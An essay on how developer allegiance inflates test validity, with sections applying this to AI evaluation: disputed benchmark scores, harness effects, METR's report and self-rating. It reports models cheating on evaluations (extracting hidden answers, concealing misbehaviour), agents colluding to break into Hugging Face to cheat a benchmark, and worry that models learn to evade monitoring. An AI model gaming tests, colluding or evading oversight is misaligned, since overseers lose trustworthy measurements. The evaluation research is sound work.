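Researchers register a study by publicly posting the outcomes it will measure and the planned analyses before they see the data. Registration addresses two causes of inflated figures: unpublished studies and unreported outcomes. Lilienfeld and Jones wanted a public registry of every study that an ethics board approves.

Of the 30 heart trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials were registered before publication, while none of the earlier ones were.

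Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the fall. The trials compared drugs with placebos about as often in both periods, and unpublished failures can't explain much, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. The earlier trials more often measured something indirect, such as the narrowing of an artery, but the share finding a benefit also fell among trials whose main outcome was death, a heart attack or another clinical event, from 7 of the 14 earlier trials to 1 of the 21 later ones.

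Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on an outcome other than the main one. If the researchers could have chosen their main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the trials might have looked successful, which is close to the old rate.

This is still a before-and-after comparison, so other changes around 2000, such as a shortage of effective new heart drugs, could have contributed. A public body was also a main funder of the trials. Companies gave money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, but they probably had less control over them than a test publisher has over its own study. Oostrom provides more direct evidence about sponsorship. According to *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024), she found less sponsorship bias in drug trials once researchers had to register them.

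Brodeur and colleagues studied economics, where researchers can register a trial without saying much about how they will analyse it. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading journals. If researchers nudge results past the 5% threshold, too many results will be only just significant and too few will just miss. Registration alone made no detectable difference to this pattern, but the 44 articles whose authors had also filed a detailed analysis plan showed less sign of nudging, at least around that threshold.

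In psychology the evidence conflicts. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 registered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones and found almost the same share of positive results, 69% and 68%. Average effect sizes of .29 and .36 did not differ significantly. The registered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 people compared with 116.

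This null result does not rule out a useful effect. The model estimated the effect of registration at −.04 on the z scale, with a 99% confidence interval from −.12 to .04. The gap between developers' and independent studies of the three actuarial risk tools was .10 on the same scale, so the interval includes an effect large enough to remove a gap of that size.

Researchers also depart from their plans. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 300 registered plans with the published papers and found inconsistencies in six important parts of the studies, including how researchers measured their variables. In related work, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues found inconsistencies mainly in data collection, statistical models and the rules for excluding people. A developer could use any of these departures to raise a validity coefficient.

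Registered Reports are a stricter form of preregistration, in which a journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of 71 Registered Reports, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary psychology articles. Some of that difference may be because researchers choose the format for riskier ideas. But the format removes an obvious reason for leaving out a disappointing validity coefficient, because the journal has already agreed to publish the study whatever it finds.

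Many validation studies use old records, so a developer may have seen the data before registering the study. A publisher testing a client's staff may never need an ethics board's approval, so its study could stay outside the kind of registry that Lilienfeld and Jones proposed. They warn that researchers can add measures after approval, or combine two correlated measures into a new one after seeing the data. Registration also doesn't stop a developer from choosing a favourable criterion. An integrity test's publisher, for example, can register self-reported theft as its only outcome and follow the plan exactly.

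### Blind scoring

Blind scoring withholds information that might influence raters. In a study of old case files, someone removes every mention of later offences before the raters score the files. Whoever judges the outcome shouldn't know the test scores either. In court work, an office could pass files to experts without telling them which side asked for the assessment.

In an experiment by Murrie and colleagues, experts' scores drifted towards the side they believed had hired them. This is indirect evidence that blinding raters would help, since experts who don't know which side hired them can't lean towards it. A comparable experiment in validation research would be inexpensive. Two groups of raters would score the same files, with the outcomes removed for one group only, and the difference between their AUCs would show how much knowing the outcomes had inflated the result.

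Blinding can fail if the files reveal the outcome, for example because the notes on one man stop at the date of his arrest. It also doesn't affect how researchers choose the criterion or report the results. In the studies of the PHQ-9 algorithm, the developers and their associates blinded interviewers more often than independent teams did, yet reported higher sensitivity.

### Getting opponents to work together

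Lilienfeld and Jones urged researchers who disagree about a test to study it together, after first agreeing on the design and on which results would count for or against it. Each side then has a reason to object to choices that favour the other. Lilienfeld and Jones thought it would be easy to find people with opposite views of the Rorschach, but harder to get them to talk to each other.

They took their model from parapsychology. Ray Hyman, a sceptical psychologist, and Charles Honorton, a parapsychologist, had argued in print about the ganzfeld experiments, in which a person in mild sensory isolation tries to identify a picture that someone elsewhere is looking at. In a joint statement in 1986, they agreed that the overall result was statistically significant and that selective reporting or multiple analyses couldn't reasonably explain it. They still disagreed about whether it was evidence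 of psychic ability, but they agreed that only new experiments could settle that, run by a wider range of researchers under stricter standards.

For predictive tools, the mixed team that tested Epic's second sepsis model in 2026 comes close, and it largely confirmed Epic's figures. One case can't show that such teams are generally less biased. The broader evidence is only correlational. Luborsky and colleagues found smaller psychotherapy effects when co-authors' allegiances differed.

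Opponents may also agree on something wrong. A risk tool's developer and its critic might both accept police records as the criterion, even though the police miss much of the violence.

### Replication on data the developer doesn't hold

An outsider who reanalyses the developer's data can catch errors and unreported outcomes, but can't recover data on people who were never included. An independent study with a new sample avoids nearly every cause of inflation, because the developer has no control over the sample, the scoring or the report.

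The clearest figures come from general psychology. Kvarven and colleagues, cited by Brodeur and colleagues, compared meta-analyses of 15 findings with large, multi-laboratory replications of the same findings. The meta-analyses gave significantly larger effects in 12 of the 15 cases, and the effects were about three times as large on average. Pooling many published studies evidently didn't remove the bias in them. But the meta-analyses covered work by all kinds of researchers, so the factor of three doesn't measure allegiance.

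Replication has shown that some tests, such as Epic's first sepsis model, are less accurate in ordinary use than first reported. But replication is rare, as Siontis and colleagues found for medical risk models, and a publisher can obstruct it by withholding the scoring key.

A developer can also blame an outsider's low result on careless raters or unsuitable patients. It would help if, before the outsider began, the developer had to state the conditions for a fair evaluation, including how much training the raters need.

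### Coding allegiance in meta-analyses

Lilienfeld and Jones wanted every meta-analysis of a test to record researchers' allegiance, and suggested coding the second author's as well as the first's. Recording allegiance doesn't remove bias from any study, but it shows whether results differ with allegiance, as it did for risk tools, integrity tests and the PHQ-9.

The method fails if studies don't disclose who had a stake in the test, if there are too few developer studies to compare, or if reviewers disagree about who counts as a developer, as they did about whether to count translators.

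Van den Akker and colleagues suggest that meta-analysts also code whether each study was registered. Coding both registration and developer involvement would allow a direct test of whether registration shrinks the gap between developers and outsiders. But with studies spread evenly across the four groups (developer or outsider, registered or not), detecting a .10 change in the gap would take about four times as many studies as detecting a .10 gap.

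### Who pays the checker?

When a publisher hires an outside laboratory, the study looks independent, but the laboratory may want another contract. Credit rating agencies face the same conflict. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies probably had more business at stake.

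*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites that comparison as background to a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, which was less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors were presumably not taking all of them.

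The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The team randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges that didn't compete for these audits re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
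4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

To find out how much auditors misreported under the old system, the team also had the colleges re-measure emissions at some of the other plants. For airborne particles, auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the legal limit and that 73% of them were just below it, at three-quarters of the limit or more. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit.

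Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, and by 19 points after adjusting for plants that hadn't filed a report. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from recruiting more honest auditors. The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved.

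Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply in the new system when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay helped, but all of those auditors received the new terms at the same time. The team doubts that some parts would work alone. For instance, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some re-measurement.

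To validate tests, hospitals or employers could pay into a common fund, which would choose a qualified research team by lot and pay it a fixed fee. The fund would also set the criterion and the length of follow-up. A second team would rescore a random sample of the files and check the outcome records.

For tests, a 20% sample might be too small. Suppose a study has 200 people, half of whom reoffend, and its raters give the reoffenders three extra points on a scale where a single score has a standard error of three points. Rescoring 20% of the files (40) would detect this bias about 60% of the time, and rescoring 80 would detect it nearly 90% of the time.

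Other parts of the analogy are weaker. A second team can remeasure a chimney ten days later, but it can't repeat a five-year follow-up, and rescoring files doesn't show whether the criterion was a good one. The auditors in Gujarat often made up readings, whereas test developers probably make most of their favourable choices in good faith, so paying for accuracy might change less. Gujarat's regulator could also close plants or cut off their electricity, while a test publisher that refused to take part would lose only the customers who insisted that it did. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply in other sectors.

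### How strong is the evidence?

The table ranks the safeguards by the strength of the evidence that they reduce bias. The order is a judgement, because the studies measured such different things.

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Does any of it come from tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent appointment and pay, with re-measurement | Randomised experiment: false reports fell by about 80% | No, only from pollution audits |
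| Blind scoring | Randomised experiment: scores drifted when experts thought one side had hired them | Yes, but on scores, not validity |
| Registration with a full plan, or acceptance before results | Large differences in some comparisons, none in others | No, from medicine, economics and general psychology |
| Replication on new data | Published effects about three times as large as in replications | Yes, though patients and methods also differed |
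| Collaboration between opponents | A correlation in psychotherapy research and a few single cases | One case, Epic's second model |
| Coding allegiance in meta-analyses | Reveals gaps but doesn't reduce them | Yes |
| Disclosure | Randomised trial: no effect on reviewers' recommendations | No |

Disclosure ranks last even though a randomised trial tested it, because the trial found that reviewers ignored it. It is still worth requiring, since it takes almost no effort and helps meta-analysts code allegiance. Blind scoring ranks above registration because the evidence for it is experimental, but it would not help with a questionnaire that a computer scores against company records. For such a test, registration with a full plan would address more of the likely causes.

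## Is there evidence of the same effect in AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI model's abilities or dispositions. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that anyone with access to a model can use to score it. Companies that build some of the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, evaluate their own models, publish many of the results and use them when deciding what to release.

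Such a company can claim that its model scored well, for example by solving 80% of a set of programming tasks. It can also make the separate claim that the test is valid, meaning that a model with a high score will write good code for customers. The research on integrity tests and violence risk tools was about validity.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how valid AI safety tests look in AI companies' own studies and in outsiders' studies. In each study, researchers would score a number of models, record how often each one later misbehaved in use, and calculate the correlation between the scores and the misbehavior. Almost all the known disagreements between AI developers and outsiders are about how well a model scored. In those cases the developer sells the model being tested, not the test, so the closest parallel is a drug company's trial of its own drug.

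### Who reports the scores

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes first-party evaluation by a developer's own staff, second-party evaluation by contractors, and third-party evaluation by independent researchers. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so it could not be compared with another party's.

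When more than one organisation had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. This isn't evidence of a sponsorship effect, because the percentage counts differences in either direction.

Developers also reported less of the information needed to repeat their tests. When a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developers' reports contained none of the settings that Reuel and colleagues considered the minimum for reproducing it, and outsiders' reports contained 16.6% of them. Some of this difference may arise because part of the team's data comes from testing software that can record settings automatically, while a company's blog post contains only the settings its writer chose to include.

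Developers' omissions may matter more. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They looked for results on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial, and declining on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. In interviews, developers' staff said such disclosures got low priority unless they helped sell a product or a rule required them. Some of the researchers disclosed that they had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

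This resembles the unreported outcomes in medical trials, except that a medical trial usually names its outcomes in the methods section, so a reader can count the missing ones. If an AI developer never mentions bias, a reader can't tell whether it measured bias and disliked the result or never measured it.

### When outsiders rerun the test

In the best-known case, OpenAI said in December 2024 that its new model o3 could answer 25% of the questions in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark, later tested o3 and it scored around 10%, according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*.

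Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI owned them and had the solutions, except those to a 50-problem set that Epoch AI was preparing for independent tests. Many of the contributing mathematicians had not known of OpenAI's involvement, because Epoch AI needed the company's permission to disclose it and got that permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. In a reply reproduced in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that nobody would use the problems to train models. It added that AI companies benefit from having test questions their models have never seen.

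There are more ordinary explanations for the gap than o3 having learned the answers. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better software around the model, or an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the newer set of 290. If the two sides did use those sets, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 percentage points, so chance in the choice of problems is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap, though one set could still have been harder. Whatever the cause, OpenAI based its claim on its higher score even though it also had one close to Epoch AI's.

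FrontierMath is no longer so hard for the leading models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026, scored 98% on the benchmark's most difficult tier.

Other developers' figures have held up well. SWE-bench Pro, from the company Scale AI, is a benchmark of programming tasks, 731 of them public. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran several models on it for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. To treat every model alike, CAIS used a basic harness called Terminus-2. A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that gives a model its task, carries out its actions and records what has happened so far. CAIS also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's own programming harness.

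| Model | Developer's figure | CAIS, using Codex | CAIS, using Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | not reported | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | not reported | 56.7% |

With Terminus-2, the developers' figures are about 7 points higher than CAIS's on average, but most of this apparent sponsorship effect disappears when CAIS runs the three OpenAI models in Codex. Those three models account for the whole gap, and using their Codex results instead reduces the average gap over all five models to less than 1 point. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's figure was lower than the outside evaluator's.

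Five models from two companies are a small sample. CAIS also made these comparisons to check its own set-up, and a tester who treats the developer's figure as the target may stop looking for mistakes once the results are close. Still, the comparisons show that people can easily mistake a difference in method for a difference in honesty.

### OpenAI withdraws its endorsement

After OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, an older programming benchmark, it encouraged other developers to report SWE-bench Pro. It then audited SWE-bench Pro and, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, withdrew its recommendation.

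An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. The true share could be higher, since the detailed reviews covered only flagged tasks.

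Some faults make models look worse than they are. For instance, a test may reject correct code for not following a detail missing from the instructions. Other tests are too weak and let incomplete work pass. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with an 80.3% pass rate must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so the faults can't only have lowered scores.

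A company has an obvious reason to complain about a test that is too strict, but less reason to publicise faults that raise its models' scores or to admit that it recommended a bad benchmark. This case therefore counts against a simple explanation based on self-interest. OpenAI probably lost little, though, because scores on the benchmark were already near 80%, which left little room for a new model to show improvement. Outsiders had also already found a serious problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. CAIS had found the same loophole and closed it in its own version.

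Of these cases, the audit is the closest to a validation study, because OpenAI was checking whether the test measures what it should. But OpenAI examined only the tasks and did not compare scores with a criterion, such as how well each model's code worked for the people who used it.

### Two harnesses, two scores

Lilienfeld and Jones warned that researchers check their data for mistakes mainly when the results disappoint them. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, researchers at OpenAI, describe doing something very similar in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation in which a model has to work out the rules and goals for itself. Bigio and Sanders write that the low score puzzled them, so they looked at what the harness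 was doing.

Bigio and Sanders found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also cut off the oldest part of the record once this exceeded 175,000 characters. They turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises a long record instead of cutting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

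They add that low scores had led them to a similar discovery before. Checking only low scores this carefully would inflate a developer's average even if every correction were right. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro is a partial counterexample, because scores on that benchmark had been rising quickly.

The correction was reasonable. ARC Prize wants to compare all models through the same simple interface, and believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI wants to know how its model performs with the features its customers get. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize tested it both ways and published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The best score was 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the harness with OpenAI's context management. The harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. With reasoning effort set to "none",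 Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's context management, 34 points above its best score on the standard harness.

OpenAI cited the 99.9% score in its launch announcement and quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said that Astra had needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That result also came from the harness with OpenAI's features, a detail missing from the quotation. News reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web had published the same comparison and corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's score on the standard harness was still eight times Sol's, so the improvement was real but smaller than the reports suggested.

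ARC Prize measured both scores, so this was not a comparison between a developer's study and an independent one. The developer influenced the test conditions and the choice of which score to advertise.

It also differs from violence risk tools in what an ordinary user should expect. Most probation offices can't reproduce the conditions of a developer's study, so the lower figure is usually the better forecast. But OpenAI's settings are built into ChatGPT and Codex, so people who use those products get the developer's conditions without training or effort. For them, the higher figure may better predict how well Astra would play these games. A programmer who connects to the model another way and leaves the settings off should expect something closer to the lower figure.

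### One outside evaluator, three answers

Scoring rules can change a result substantially even when no developer chooses them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

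METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the same people ran the same model on the same tasks. If OpenAI had published only the highest and METR only the lowest, the difference would have looked like a large sponsorship effect. Anyone comparing developers' scores with outsiders' should therefore first check that both used the same rule.

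METR wasn't fully independent in this case. It had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and didn't change its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR also based its conclusion that Sol was not far more capable than other leading models partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

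Developers also decide whether outsiders get this kind of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside assessment of the leading models as voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, whose reports sometimes don't name the evaluators. Companies that expect a good result may be more willing to take part. In a promising exception to the usual arrangement, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested the safety of each other's models. A competitor has a reason to look for faults, as does a sceptic who joins a believer's study.

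### When a developer's own model does the rating

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. Epoch AI developed the scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. When Claude leads, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

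Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

Some AI raters show self-preference, which means they score their own output above work that people consider equally good. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues compared models' judgements of chatbot answers with people's. GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and an early version of Claude's answers won about 25% more often when it was the judge. GPT-3.5 didn't favour its own answers, and the team thought it had too little data for a firm conclusion. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that GPT-4 and Llama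 2 could often recognise their own writing. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, self-preference increased roughly in proportion.

Those models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. A judge may also rate its own answers higher because they are better. Researchers can distinguish this from bias only by comparing its ratings with an independent standard, such as human ratings or known correct answers.

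Anthropic's index doesn't involve choosing between two answers, so self-preference may not apply directly. A lenient rater could still give Claude credit for work that people had mostly directed. If the same rater assessed both months, constant leniency would have raised the February figure too, so it could hardly explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. A change of rater might explain it, as might a change in the records, for example if Claude now writes more of the notes the rating model uses.

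Outsiders can't check for this effect in AI evaluation without the companies' records. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor important measures.

In other work, Anthropic has compared its models' ratings with data that don't depend on a model's judgement. It had a model classify what happened in sessions of Claude Code, its programming tool, and then compared the labels with automatic logs. The logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or changing code. This check is useful, but it doesn't show whether Claude or a person was leading the work.

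A model's ratings of its own work can also be unflattering. For a report on the economic effects of AI (Anthropic, 2026), Claude rated its own success in samples of real conversations. It rated itself successful less often in more complex work, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic then cut its forecasts of productivity gains roughly in half.

### What does an AI developer have to gain?

A higher validity coefficient makes a test easier for its publisher to sell, but the result an AI developer prefers depends on what it wants to show. A reassuring result on a safety test can make it easier to release a model. A high score on a test of dangerous abilities, however, can attract customers and investors, since a model that is good at finding security flaws is valuable to companies that want to fix them.

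In June 2026 Anthropic called for a system that would let governments and AI companies jointly slow or pause risky work. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) notes that the company was also selling advanced models, including one that it says can detect and exploit security flaws at remarkable speed, and was preparing to offer shares to the public. Anthropic's figure of 26% could both alarm a regulator and impress an investor. None of this suggests that the figure is wrong, but a reader can't correct an AI developer's score by subtracting a standard allowance, as one might with a risk tool's correlation, because it isn't clear in which direction the developer would lean.

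The claim that a safety test is sound is much closer to a publisher's claim that its test is valid. A developer that relies on the safety test to justify a release always gains if people believe the test works. An allegiance effect seems most likely for this kind of claim, but this is also where there is the least evidence.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard it is to judge such a claim. Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI's monitoring detected this. METR found that reassuring because it suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. But if future models showed much less bad behaviour, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of misbehaviour on a test could therefore mean that the model is safe or that the test is failing to detect misbehaviour. METR said an ordinary pre-release evaluation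 cannot settle which is true, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

Job applicants can also guess what an integrity test is for and answer accordingly, but employers at least have some record of what their hires went on to do. Hospitals could find the faults in Epic's sepsis model because they had their own patients' records. An AI model's developer usually holds most of the records of how the model behaves in use, as well as the test results. METR had unusual access when it assessed part of an Anthropic risk report. It saw a draft of the company's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it tries to point out where its conclusions depend on non-public evidence, which readers can't check.

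The small number of leading models is a further obstacle. Suppose researchers scored 20 models on a safety test and found a correlation of .30 with how well they later behaved. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −.16 to .66, far too wide to detect a difference of .10 between developers' studies and independent ones. Successive models from one company also have much in common, so 20 models provide less information than 20 unrelated people would. Researchers could get more data by testing whether an evaluation predicts what one model does in thousands of separate situations, but the results might not apply to the next model.

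## How should an AI developer validate its own evaluation?

Suppose a laboratory has built a game to measure how well its AI agents cooperate. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, often dealing with other agents. In each round of the game, two agents agree how to split a fixed amount of computing time, and then each can keep to the agreement or quietly take more. An agent's score is the percentage of 10,000 rounds in which it keeps to the agreement. The laboratory has scored 12 models and compared their scores with how they treated other agents in ordinary use after release. The correlation is .50, so the laboratory says the game predicts cooperation in ordinary use.

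This is an ambitious claim of validity. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to make sure that test results reveal much about other settings.

### Defining a failure

The laboratory first has to decide what counts as treating another agent badly. It could count broken agreements, misleading statements, withheld information, taking more than a fair share of a common resource, or complaints from the other agent's owner. If the game predicted nothing and the laboratory tested it against five outcomes unrelated to one another across its 12 models, the highest of the five correlations would still average about .35.

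The definition of failure could even change the sign of the correlation, because cooperation between agents isn't always good. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. If a laboratory counts only broken agreements as failures, it will count agents that keep their agreements to help each other cheat as a success.

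The laboratory should therefore write down its definition, with examples of borderline cases, before anyone looks at deployment data. It should also invite objections from outsiders, including companies whose agents deal with its own. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI finds failures nobody had listed by looking at how users respond to a model. This method could help in drafting the definition, but users often don't see what agents write to each other, and an agent that has lost computing time may not notice.

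A developer also needs to choose the dates its data will cover before seeing the data. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that rates of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. A developer that chose its two weeks afterwards could therefore pick a flattering period. Williams and colleagues committed in advance to the period from 7 to 21 days after release.

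### Twelve models, not 120,000 rounds

The laboratory has data from 120,000 rounds of its game. Treating them as independent observations would give a 95% interval of .496 to .504 around the correlation of .50. But the claim is that models with higher scores behave better, and the laboratory has only 12 models to support it. Playing more rounds would make each model's score more precise, but it would not show whether the next model will fit the pattern.

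With Fisher's z, 12 models give a standard error of 1/√9, or .33, and an interval of about −.10 to .83. The table shows how slowly it narrows:

| Distinct models | 95% interval around a correlation of .50 |
|---|---|
| 4 | −.89 to .99 |
| 12 | −.10 to .83 |
| 30 | .17 to .73 |
| 100 | .34 to .63 |
| 200 | .39 to .60 |

So the game may be an excellent predictor or a useless one. The interval is also valid only if the 12 models are unrelated. If they instead belong to three families of four, and models in the same family correlate at .7 both on the game and in deployment, the 12 models provide about as much information as five unrelated ones.

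In a sample this small, the choice of which models to include can change the correlation considerably. Suppose one model scores a standard deviation above average on the game but behaves a standard deviation worse than average in deployment. Leaving it out would raise the correlation from .50 to about .65. The laboratory could easily justify the omission, perhaps because few customers used the model or because it was only a preview. The laboratory therefore needs a rule for which models count, such as every model it released to customers between two dates, and it has to apply the rule before it sees the outcomes.

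The laboratory also has to freeze the game, because developers keep revising their tests. Any model whose deployment record influenced a revision belongs to the development sample. If the laboratory adjusted the game until it fitted eight of the models, it can test the game only on the other four, which are too few to establish anything. To show that nothing changed later, the laboratory could give an outsider a copy of the instructions, the opposing agents, the harness and the scoring program before anyone knows the outcomes.

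Competing developers can get more models by testing each other's, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. To validate the cooperation game this way, each company would also have to report how its models later behaved, using the same definition of failure.

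### Logs and labels

Williams and colleagues say that the strongest evidence about how a model will behave in use comes from data that only developers have. Outsiders rarely get this data, even when they have broad access to other information. Anthropic allows its staff to share nearly everything with evaluators from METR, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that user data are an exception. Customers would expect this exception, but it prevents METR from independently checking whether a test predicted what customers' agents did.

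Outsiders may be able to analyze the logs without reading them. They could write the analysis program, test it on invented records and send it to the laboratory, which would run it on the real logs and return only the number of failures for each model. If the program also changed each count by a couple of failures at random, it would be harder to learn anything about any one customer. This would hardly affect the correlation, since a count of 40 failures already varies by about six through chance.

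The laboratory could still leave some logs out. But when its agent deals with an agent run by another company, that company has its own record of the exchange. Outsiders could ask several of these companies for a random sample of their records and check whether the laboratory's logs contain the same exchanges, much as hospitals used their own patients' records to check Epic's sepsis model.

Public data are a weaker substitute for private data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers using them to connect private evidence with public evaluation. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which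 of two models would behave better 64% of the time. That is useful for evaluating chatbots, but old conversations between people and chatbots contain little about how agents treat each other.

People outside the laboratory could then label each exchange as a failure or not. Labelling 2,000 exchanges for each of the 12 models would take 1,200 hours at three minutes per exchange. If 2% of exchanges were failures, each model's failure rate would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. The labellers shouldn't know which model they are looking at or how it scored on the game.

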